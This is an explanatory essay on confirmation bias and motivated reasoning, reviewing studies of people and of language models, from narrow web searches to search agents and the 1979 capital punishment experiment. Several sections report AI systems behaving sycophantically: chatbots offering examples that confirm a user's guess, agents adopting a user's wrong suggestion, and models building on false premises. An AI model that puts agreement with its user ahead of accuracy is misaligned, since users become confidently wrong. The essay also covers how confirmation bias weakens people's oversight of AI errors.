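People may miss the other side of an issue because of how they word a search, even if they don't want to avoid it. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote a search term they would use to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis then judged whether each term leaned towards one answer, as "caffeine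 health risks" does.

Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned one way. They tended to lean towards what the searcher already believed, though the correlations were weak, at 0.13 to 0.24. In another group, 713 people each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of this group said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, and the correlation hardly changed when they were left out.

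The researchers then tested how the wording of a search affects beliefs. Across six studies, they randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google with one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations in the direction of their search terms. When the researchers showed people identical results but told them that these came from different searches, their beliefs did not differ, so the words alone did not cause the effect.

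Answers from ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model, had a similar effect. The groups differed by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view. The wording of a search could also affect what people did. In a study of 346 students, 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

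These effects are larger than people's own searches would produce, because most of the terms people wrote themselves did not lean either way. One study measured people's initial beliefs, search terms and final beliefs. Among people who used their own terms, a one-point difference in initial belief predicted a 0.64-point difference after the search, and the direction of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of that. When everyone instead searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks", the predicted difference fell to 0.55 points. On this topic, then, the wording of searches helped beliefs persist, but only modestly.

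Searching again did not help in a small study of 130 people. In another study, researchers asked people, before they searched, to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the difference between the two groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale.

Changing the results was more promising. Participants who received results or chatbot answers covering both sides ended up with different beliefs from those who received narrower ones, and rated the information just as useful and relevant. But Leung and Urminsky measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. They acknowledge that a broader search could expose some people to misinformation they would otherwise have missed. They also chose topics on which people are fairly open to persuasion, so the benefit may be smaller in a heated political dispute.

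### Questions that contain a premise

A search engine selects from existing pages, but a language model writes its answer in response to the question. If the question contains an assumption, the model may elaborate on it instead of checking it. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, give the example of monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer. A user can ask whether scientists have shown that small doses are harmful, or ask which health risks scientists have proved. The second question assumes that scientists have proved some.

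Kim and Torr tested three small models from 2024 on one neutral and two leading wordings of each question. On the questions taken from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to elicit common misconceptions, Mistral 7B answered 64% correctly with the neutral wording, and 57% and 52% with the leading ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 43% and 52% on each wording, but answered only 4% of the questions correctly under all three. Some of that inconsistency would probably appear even if the researchers repeated the same wording three times.

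The models were much steadier on two other collections, one of multiple-choice questions and one of yes/no questions. By Kim and Torr's figures, no model lost more than two percentage points there under either leading wording, although they describe the declines as comparable. A fixed set of answers may leave a model less room to develop the premise.

A suggestion can influence even an answer that is a single number. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected more than 350,000 recommendations from two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model read a product description and recommended a price, and most prompts also mentioned a price that someone else had suggested. Both models' recommendations moved towards the suggested price, but less so as it became economically implausible. Claude generally gave more weight to a suggestion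 from a consulting firm than to one from an intern, while GPT made this distinction mainly when the suggestion matched its own recommendation.

It is sensible for an AI to give some weight to an expert's suggestion, but the user may then count that suggestion twice. A manager who mentions a price and gets a similar one back may take the answer for an independent second opinion, when it is partly based on the manager's own price.

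### Chatbots that supply agreeable examples

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to put agreement with its user ahead of accuracy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) treat it as biased sampling. A sycophantic source draws its examples as if the user's hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased source draws them from the world as it is.

Suppose the true rule for a set of triples is "even numbers", a user guesses "even numbers increasing by 2", and a chatbot offers 8-10-12 as an example. Among whole numbers from 1 to 100, 48 triples fit the guess and 125,000 fit the true rule. If the user assumes the chatbot picked at random from the triples that fit the rule, 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as probable under the guess as under the true rule, so the user will become almost certain of the guess. But if the chatbot looked for a triple that fits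 the guess, it was equally likely to offer 8-10-12 under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the example should not change the user's confidence.

Batista and Griffiths also prove a more general result. They assume that users hold each hypothesis h with the probability P(h) that the evidence so far gives it, and that the chatbot then generates an example d from whichever hypothesis the user states. Across all users, each example therefore turns up with exactly the probability P(d) that a user would have expected. The average posterior for h is the sum, over all possible examples, of

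P(h given d) × P(d) = P(d given h) × P(h)

Given h, the probabilities of all the examples add up to 1, so the total is P(h), the value before the conversation, as conservation of expected evidence requires. On average, the users have learned nothing, because the chatbot's examples depend only on what the users already believed.

A user who keeps receiving examples that a chatbot generates from the same hypothesis becomes more and more confident in it. If users start out evenly divided between two hypotheses, they can stay evenly divided but become almost certain, so half of them are almost certain of something false. This can happen even to unbiased users if they don't know how the chatbot chooses its examples.

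Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of the 2-4-6 task in which the true rule was "all three numbers are even". Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them a new triple, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

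| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Show triples that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the task, with no instructions about triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Show triples that break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Show random even-number triples from a prepared list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The unmodified chatbot, in the second row, raised confidence about as much as the one told to confirm each guess. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than about 11 points. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the unmodified chatbot. Most still didn't find it, but they were right to lose confidence, since the triples had usually shown that their first guess was wrong.

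The difference in success between people who saw confirming triples and people who saw disconfirming ones could be due to chance. Dropout before the final rating was also uneven, at 16% in the random group and 2% in the confirming group. This cannot explain the main result, because average confidence in the random group would still have fallen by about 48 points even if everyone who dropped out had kept the same confidence throughout.

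The unmodified chatbot may have chosen its examples for reasons other than pleasing the user. A triple like 8-10-12 is a natural continuation of 2-4-6, and a model trained to produce likely text might offer it to anyone. Batista and Griffiths list consistency with the conversation as one of several possible causes. They also told a fifth chatbot to praise participants' thinking but gave it no instructions about triples. In that group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, slightly more than with the unmodified chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than flattery.

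Agreeable chatbots also seem to make people surer of themselves outside number puzzles. Batista and Griffiths describe two studies from 2025. In one, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. In the other, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made users in conflicts with other people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

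In both studies, users preferred the sycophantic answers. Rathje's participants rated them higher in quality and were more willing to use the system again. Cheng's participants saw the sycophantic models as less biased. People who choose a chatbot by how good its answers seem may therefore choose one that adapts to their beliefs, and some may discount an AI that disagrees with them.

### Search agents with a planted hypothesis

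A language-model agent writes its own search queries and decides which results to read, so it can collect one-sided evidence even if no search engine or other chatbot skews the results. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models in small worlds with invented names and facts, so the models could not answer from memory. Each world had a question and 19 to 29 short documents.

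The experiment on confirmation bias used 200 worlds with questions such as who wrote a certain set of tables. In each world, three first-hand records from the time supported the correct author, and three later attributions supported a wrong one. An agent had eight actions and could use each to run a keyword search or open a document. In one condition, it received only the question. In another, the user also named the wrong author, saying they believed this was the answer but were not sure, and asked the agent to check.

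Xiao and Yu recorded separately whether the agent's searches retrieved any document supporting the correct answer, whether the agent opened one, and what it finally answered. They left Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison because missing responses made its results unreliable. The first three columns of figures in the table show how far each measure fell, in percentage points, when the user suggested the wrong answer. A negative figure means the measure rose. The last column shows how often a model given the wrong suggestion still gave that answer after opening contrary evidence.

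| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in retrieving contrary evidence | Fall in opening it | Wrong suggestion adopted after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
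| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

The two GPT models lost more than 40 points of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer, mainly because their searches stopped finding the contrary evidence. With the suggestion, 79% of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, compared with 14% without it. For Sol, the share rose from 15% to 68%. The search tool matched keywords, so a query with that name tended to return documents that contained it, much as a search for "caffeine health risks" tends to return pages about risks. Searching for the name doesn't necessarily show a preference for the user's answer, because it is also an obvious way to check that answer.

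Qwen3-Next usually retrieved contrary evidence but often did not open it. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened it nearly as often with the suggestion as without, but gave the wrong answer more often. After opening contrary evidence, GLM-5 adopted the wrong answer 1% of the time without the suggestion and 25% of the time with it. The other three Claude models showed no detectable harm. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 failed at a different stage from the GPT models, but without separate measures for each stage they would look like milder cases of the same problem.

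Because the user supplied the hypothesis, these results could reflect sycophancy or reasonable trust in the user as well as confirmation bias. When the user suggested the correct answer, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points, so relying on the user helps if the user is usually right. The researchers also asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching. This had smaller and less consistent effects, but it was a weak test because a model has no basis for guessing about a fictional author.

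The order of search results also affected what agents concluded. In a separate set of worlds, agents could take only three actions, and the first page of results always contained one document for the correct answer, one for a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. Placing the wrong document above the correct one made nine of the ten models detectably more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by between 7.6 and 66 points. When the models instead received all the relevant evidence in full, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next, of 7.5 points. The two conditions differed in several ways, so the comparison does not identify the exact cause. But a model can be insensitive to order when it reads all the evidence and still depend heavily on order when it has to search.

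Xiao and Yu then tried two instructions on six of the models, again with the wrong suggestion from the user. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Search for contrary evidence | Read both sides |
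|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Telling the agent to search for contrary evidence worked better than telling it to read both sides, probably because an agent that has seen only one candidate can follow the second instruction without looking for another. Along with their gains, Luna and Sol retrieved and opened contrary evidence much more often.

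GLM-5 gained 30 points although it opened contrary evidence hardly more often than before, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. The gain was also larger than the drop the wrong suggestion had caused, so the instruction may have improved the model's answers in general. The researchers could have checked this by also giving the instruction to agents that had received no suggestion.

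After being told to look for contrary evidence, MiniMax M2.5 opened it more often, by 7 points, but became less accurate. It had already adopted the wrong suggestion in 45% of the cases where it had opened contrary evidence, so opening more did not address its main weakness.

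## How contrary evidence is judged by a stricter standard

Finding contrary evidence does not help much if the reader then finds a reason to dismiss it. Psychologists who study this problem in people call it biased assimilation, which means rating the same evidence as stronger when it supports one's view than when it opposes it. The usual explanation is that people look harder for flaws in results they dislike.

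### How one-sided checking misleads

In the 1991 book *How We Know What Isn't So*, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich wrote that people ask "can I believe this?" about a conclusion they like and "must I believe this?" about one they dislike. One decent reason is therefore enough for them to accept the conclusion they like, while one decent objection is enough for them to reject the one they dislike.

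Almost every study can be criticized. The sample may be small, the groups may differ in some way that matters, or the measure may only roughly capture what the researchers cared about. Readers who dislike a result tend to look for such flaws, and they usually find one and give the study less weight. When they like the result, they have little reason to look, so they often miss flaws that are just as serious.

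The engineer from the earlier examples again has a prior of 0.8, or +2 in base-2 log odds, and ten findings that count as +1 or −1 each, five on each side. Suppose four of the five findings on each side have a flaw that should halve their weight. If the engineer checks all ten, each side adds up to 3 and the probability stays at 0.8. If the engineer checks only the contrary findings, the total is 2 + 5 − 3 = 4, or odds of 16 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.94 even though every objection the engineer raised was correct.

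Checking some findings more closely than others can be reasonable, because time is limited and a surprising result is more likely to contain an error. The mistake is to treat the unchecked findings as sound. An engineer who has found flaws in four of five contrary findings has also learned that flaws are common. Unless there is reason to think the supporting findings are better, each of them should count for about 0.6 instead of 1, which brings the total back to 3 on each side.

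### The capital punishment experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on uneven scrutiny. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment whose views were strong and consistent. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted capital punishment, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

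Students first saw a card with only the study's result and reported how their views had changed. They then read about its method and some criticisms, rated the study on scales from −8 to 8, and reported again how their views had changed.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated this procedure online with 118 people. The table shows how much higher each group rated the study that found deterrence than the study that did not. A negative figure means the group rated the study that found deterrence lower.

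| Rating | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done, 1979 | 3.1 | −1.8 |
| How convincing, 1979 | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| How well done, repeat | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| How convincing, repeat | 4.1 | −2.2 |

The biased ratings are therefore easy to reproduce, even 35 years later with a different kind of participant. They do not prove an error by themselves, because someone with good grounds for an opinion should have some doubts about a study that contradicts it.

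The 1979 students also reported their views at two points. After seeing only the result of the study that found no deterrence, supporters said they had moved 0.7 points against capital punishment. After reading the method and the criticisms, they said the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour. Opponents reversed in the same way after the study that found deterrence, from 0.4 points in favour to 0.9 against. The result alone seems to have swayed the students until they found something to object to in the details, but the repeat does not support this reading, because neither group reported moving towards the contrary result even before reading the details.

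### Whether attitudes move apart

Lord and colleagues also claimed that people with opposite views move further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. By the end, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points less.

These figures are people's own estimates of how much their attitudes changed. Someone who has just written a critique of a contrary study may feel more certain even if their attitude hasn't changed. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation on two controversial issues, and participants again reported that their attitudes on capital punishment had shifted. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the experiment has found that the two sides moved further apart.

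Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. They reserved the term for people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one. Someone who moves from a neutral view to a moderate one may simply have formed an opinion. Kuhn and Lao also suggested that merely thinking about the topic could produce the changes that researchers had attributed to the evidence.

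The original design cannot test that possibility, because everyone read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock therefore ran a larger experiment that randomly assigned each participant two reports. Each report found that capital punishment reduced crime, found that it increased crime, or was inconclusive. The article gives 683 participants, which *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects to 686.

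Supporters and opponents of capital punishment both changed their views in the direction of the evidence. In both groups, reading two reports in favour of deterrence, rather than two against it, raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale. Support for capital punishment itself changed less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and the opponents' change could be due to chance.

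The estimates for belief in deterrence even count against the idea that people discount contrary evidence. Each report against deterrence lowered supporters' belief by 0.36 points, while each report in favour raised it by 0.12. Opponents moved 0.31 points for a report that contradicted their view and 0.20 for one that supported it. These differences may partly reflect the ends of the scale, since someone already near the top cannot move much higher. The same limit makes the results on support for capital punishment less informative. Opponents who read one report on each side averaged about 1.8 on a scale that starts at 1, so they had little room to become more opposed.

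Two more experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, had similar results. Across all three, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages cannot rule out a few individuals who moved the other way, and that people may react differently when arguing with an opponent. *Confronting core issues* reports an experiment on the second possibility, in which the language model GPT-3 wrote arguments against the political positions each participant cared about most. Attitudes became more extreme, but only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

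Of the two claims made in 1979, the one about how people rate studies has held up better than the one about how their beliefs change. People reliably rate studies that contradict their views as worse, but they usually still move a little towards what those studies found. This is possible because a reader can think a study is poor and still count it as weak evidence.

### Medical tests and reading times

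People rate contrary evidence more harshly, but their ratings don't show whether they also examine it more closely. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this directly in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Participants put saliva on a strip of paper to test themselves for a made-up enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some participants believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency.

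The test paper stayed unchanged in both groups, and the only difference between them was what they had been told this meant. Participants for whom it meant a bad result waited longer before deciding that the test was finished, and were more likely to test again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more unusual things in their recent habits that might have affected it.

In another of their experiments, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, expecting to work with the one they chose. They needed less information to decide that a dislikable student was the less intelligent of the two than to decide that he was the more intelligent. Stopping early when the evidence supports the preferred conclusion is also a form of uneven scrutiny, because further evidence might have changed the answer.

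In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) asked students to rate the strength of arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. They first told the students to be objective and set their feelings aside. They also timed them and asked them to list the thoughts they had while reading.

Students rated arguments for their own side as stronger. Those with the firmest views and the most political knowledge spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments against their side, and most of the extra thoughts they listed were criticisms of the argument. The extra time alone would be weak evidence of bias, because people may need longer to understand arguments that are less familiar to them. Students with weaker views and less knowledge were more balanced, but they still listed about three times as many thoughts that helped their side as hurt it.

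Taber and Lodge measured students' attitudes before and after their study. Unlike the researchers who repeated the capital punishment experiment, they found that attitudes became more extreme, especially among the most knowledgeable students. But in one part of the study, students could choose whose arguments to read and tended to choose their own side's. This selective exposure may explain some of the change.

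### How large the bias is, and on which side

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments on political bias with more than 18,000 participants. Participants judged information that was identical except for which political side it favoured. On average, they rated it more highly when it favoured their own side. The average correlation was 0.245, which corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation, and it was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* reports that liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to deny science that conflicts with their attitudes.

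Critics, including Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, object that these experiments do not separate bias from differing priors. Liberals and conservatives want different conclusions, but they also start with different beliefs about the facts, so they may be justified in rating the same study differently. The 0.245 figure therefore measures how differently people treat the same evidence, and only some unknown part of that difference is error.

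People also favour expected results on less political subjects. Allard, Clavien and Molina Pérez (2023), in *Nudging accurate scientific communication*, asked 2,425 people in two experiments to imagine being science journalists. In the first experiment, participants gave their opinion on a question, such as whether a new drug for high blood pressure worked. They then read about two studies with opposite results and decided how much emphasis to give each in an article. The studies had 40 or 200 participants, and only one had a randomized control group. The researchers varied these features independently of the results.

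Participants strongly preferred large samples and randomized designs, so they did pay attention to quality. But they also preferred positive results and results that matched their initial opinion. Reminding some participants to be accurate did not reduce the preference for expected results, and neither did giving others the hypothesis that the treatment had no effect alongside the hypothesis that it worked.

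### Whether ability or expertise protects people

Skill in reasoning could make people fairer, or it could help them find objections to whatever they dislike. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested these possibilities in 2013 with 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw the results of a trial of a skin cream for rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
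| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of those who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. At first glance it seems to work, because 223 is by far the largest of the four numbers. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results about crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. In each version, the researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, which reversed the correct answer.

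People with better numerical skills did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, their skills helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed with each other more than the least numerate did. Kahan and colleagues called this "motivated numeracy". They proposed that numerate people accept the tempting wrong answer when they like it, and work out the percentages only when they dislike it.

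The idea became widely known, but two later studies did not reproduce the central result, that politically motivated reasoning is stronger among more numerate people. Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication in 2021, with the methods and analysis fixed in advance. Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand followed in 2023 with a study of a large sample chosen to represent the US population.

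Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on "myside bias", their term for judging evidence in favour of one's own opinions, and concluded in 2013 that it has very little relation to intelligence. Numerate people read tables of results more accurately, but they do not seem more even-handed about which results they check. Knowing more about a subject does not usually reduce the bias either, and Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students were the most one-sided. The failure to replicate motivated numeracy does not refute Taber and Lodge's result, which concerns political knowledge rather than numeracy.

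### Dismissing or accepting an AI system's answer

An AI system's answer can also be contrary evidence. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments in which people whose expectations had been confirmed tended to dismiss AI suggestions that contradicted them, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning. A September 2026 University of Michigan study also found that people discounted AI answers that disagreed with them. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

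People may resist persuasion by an AI less than persuasion by a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a human. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something whose mind they cannot change, so they do not rehearse the reasons for their own view.

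Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when participants read a message they could not answer. The experiments compare two supposed sources of the same kind of message, so they do not rule out that people discount contrary answers from both. But they suggest that some of the resistance comes from the act of arguing.

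### Checking an AI system's mistakes

For people who trust an AI, contrary evidence is evidence that the AI is wrong, and they need to take it seriously. This matters for scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple forms of help make people better at catching an AI's errors.

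Researchers recruited 106 freelancers and gave each 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then saw the answer and explanation given by GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers had told them that the model was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants then revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final judgement. Half of them also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

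The guidance did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting the model's answer every time and skipping the research.

After the research, participants were on average even more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

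This reasoning is not absurd. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding no contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, in favour of the answer, so confidence should rise slightly. But finding a contradiction has a ratio of 1/6, and confidence should then fall a lot. In base-2 logarithms, the average change over all wrong answers is

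0.7 × 0.44 − 0.3 × 2.58 = −0.47

The average can never be positive, whatever the figures. When an answer is wrong, the likelihood ratio in its favour has an average of

sum of P(result if wrong) × [P(result if right) ÷ P(result if wrong)] = sum of P(result if right) = 1

and the average of the logarithms cannot be more than the logarithm of the average, which is 0. People who weigh their research correctly should therefore lose confidence in wrong answers on average, even if they gain confidence in many of them. The participants gained it. They probably gave too much weight to finding nothing, or too little to signs of trouble.

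Two things weaken the case that confirmation bias was responsible. The model was wrong on only 12 questions, and the easily available information on these may be misleading. The study also had no group that researched the same questions without first seeing the model's answer, so it could not measure how much the first belief mattered. Participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they were not wholly uncritical.

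The guidance was also poor, as might be expected from a model that had not identified its own mistakes. For the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers asked 192 people to answer difficult questions while chatting with GPT-3.5, and showed half of them the model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Seeing both sides may have kept people from doing worse than the model, but it did not help them outperform it.

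These results seem to conflict with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but it is also consistent with people answering on their own when they knew the answer and trusting the model otherwise. That strategy can beat both the person and the model even if the person can't spot the model's errors, but its advantage shrinks as models improve and there are fewer questions that only the person can answer.

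## Telling wishes apart from prior beliefs

When supporters and opponents of capital punishment rate the same study differently, it could be because of their wishes or their prior beliefs. A source they trust may persuade someone who doubts the result because of what they already know, but someone who simply dislikes the result may reject it whatever the source.

### How a wish can influence a conclusion

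The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account of motivated reasoning in 1990. She argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can build a case that would convince a neutral observer. A smoker cannot just decide that smoking is harmless, but may come to believe that the risk is small because a relative who smoked into old age comes to mind sooner than one who died young.

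Kunda distinguished accuracy goals (wanting the correct conclusion, whatever it is) from directional goals (wanting a particular conclusion). The two can work together. In *Motivated explanation*, Patterson, Operskalski and Barbey (2015) point out that people whose well-being depends on an explanation have a strong reason to get it right. They also cite experiments in which people who expected others to judge their results thought more carefully and showed less of some biases.

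Toby Bolsen and colleagues tried to create each kind of goal in a 2014 experiment on a US energy law, summarised in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026). Participants who expected to have to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more than a comparison group did. Those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law answered no differently from the comparison group. Either most people were already trying to be accurate, or the instruction was too weak to make them try harder.

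A reasoner can also be one-sided without wanting to reach a particular conclusion. Patterson and colleagues suggest that an open-minded person may look first for reasons to believe an explanation, find some, and then see less point in looking for objections.

### Why a wish can look like a prior

Suppose two engineers both put the probability that a worn tool caused the defects at 0.8. The first engineer's evidence supports odds of 4 to 1. The second engineer's evidence supports only even odds, but this engineer designed the parts and would much rather blame the tool than the design. That wish multiplies the second engineer's odds by 4. Both engineers then learn of two findings that count against the tool.

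| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the evidence supports at the start | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Effect of the wish on the odds | None | × 4 |
| Stated probability at the start | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After a finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After another with a ratio of 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An observer who hears only the stated probabilities cannot tell which engineer has the wish. The political scientist Andrew Little has shown that this holds generally for a common model of motivated belief. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, describes a person who likes believing some things more than others but also pays a mental cost for departing from the evidence. The person's belief in possibility *i* is then proportional to

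q(i) × e^v(i)

where q(i) is the probability that the evidence supports and v(i) is how much the person likes believing it. Evidence also works by multiplying odds, so a wish has the same effect as an extra piece of evidence that the person received earlier.

Little (2025) treats the problem formally. The abstract of an earlier paper, *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, states the central result that anyone with a directional motive of this kind has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a reasoner with no such motive who would hold identical beliefs after any signal. Comparing how two parties' supporters respond to the same news therefore cannot show whether wishes influenced them. For the same reason, showing that an unbiased person could have responded in the same way is no evidence that wishes played no part.

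Judgments of a source's reliability can't distinguish a wish from a prior belief either. In the earlier example of a surprising report, an unbiased reasoner's belief fell from 0.95 to 0.68, and the chance that the source was reliable fell to 0.29. A person whose evidence supports only even odds, but whose wish multiplies those odds by 19, would end with the same two figures.

The equivalence assumes that the wish has a fixed strength and that both people agree on how much weight each finding deserves. If a wish instead led someone to halve the weight of every contrary finding, ten balanced findings would raise their belief from 0.8 to 0.96. A Bayesian who accepted the true likelihood ratios would not show that rise, whatever their prior. But a Bayesian who thought the contrary findings were unreliable could show the same rise, so an experimenter has to know how reliable the findings really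 are.

Other data could distinguish the two engineers. An auditor could check what evidence each had at the start. Or the second engineer could learn that a colleague had in fact designed the parts, which would remove the wish and should lower the stated probability from 0.8 to 0.5. The same news should not affect the first engineer. In an experiment, researchers can assign the wish at random, so that people with and without it begin with the same evidence on average.

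### Disagreement without wishes

James Druckman and Mary McGrath applied this reasoning to beliefs about climate change in 2019. Many studies had found that people who doubt climate change dismiss evidence for it, and researchers often attributed this to the doubters' wish to protect their political views. Druckman and McGrath argued that the doubters might instead be trying to be accurate but trust different sources. They concluded that the studies could not show how common motivated reasoning is, not that it is rare. The distinction matters for communication, because finding a messenger whom doubters trust is a promising approach only if they dismiss the evidence out of distrust for its source.

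Two people who move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence may both be reasoning correctly. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), Jern, Chang and Kemp work out when this should happen using Bayesian networks, diagrams of how hypotheses and data depend on one another. If two people agree on the likelihood ratio of a result, Bayes' rule moves them in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions if the meaning of the result depends on something else they disagree about.

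Suppose a sensor for detecting worn tools is right 80% of the time if its wires are connected correctly, but only 20% of the time if they are reversed. An engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that a tool is worn and is 90% sure that the wires are correct. A colleague thinks there is a 20% chance that the tool is worn and is 90% sure that the wires are reversed. The sensor then reports wear. For the engineer, this report has a 74% chance of occurring if the tool is worn and a 26% chance if it is not, so the engineer's estimate that the tool is worn rises from 80% to 92%. For the colleague, those two chances are swapped, so the colleague's estimate falls from 20% to 8%.

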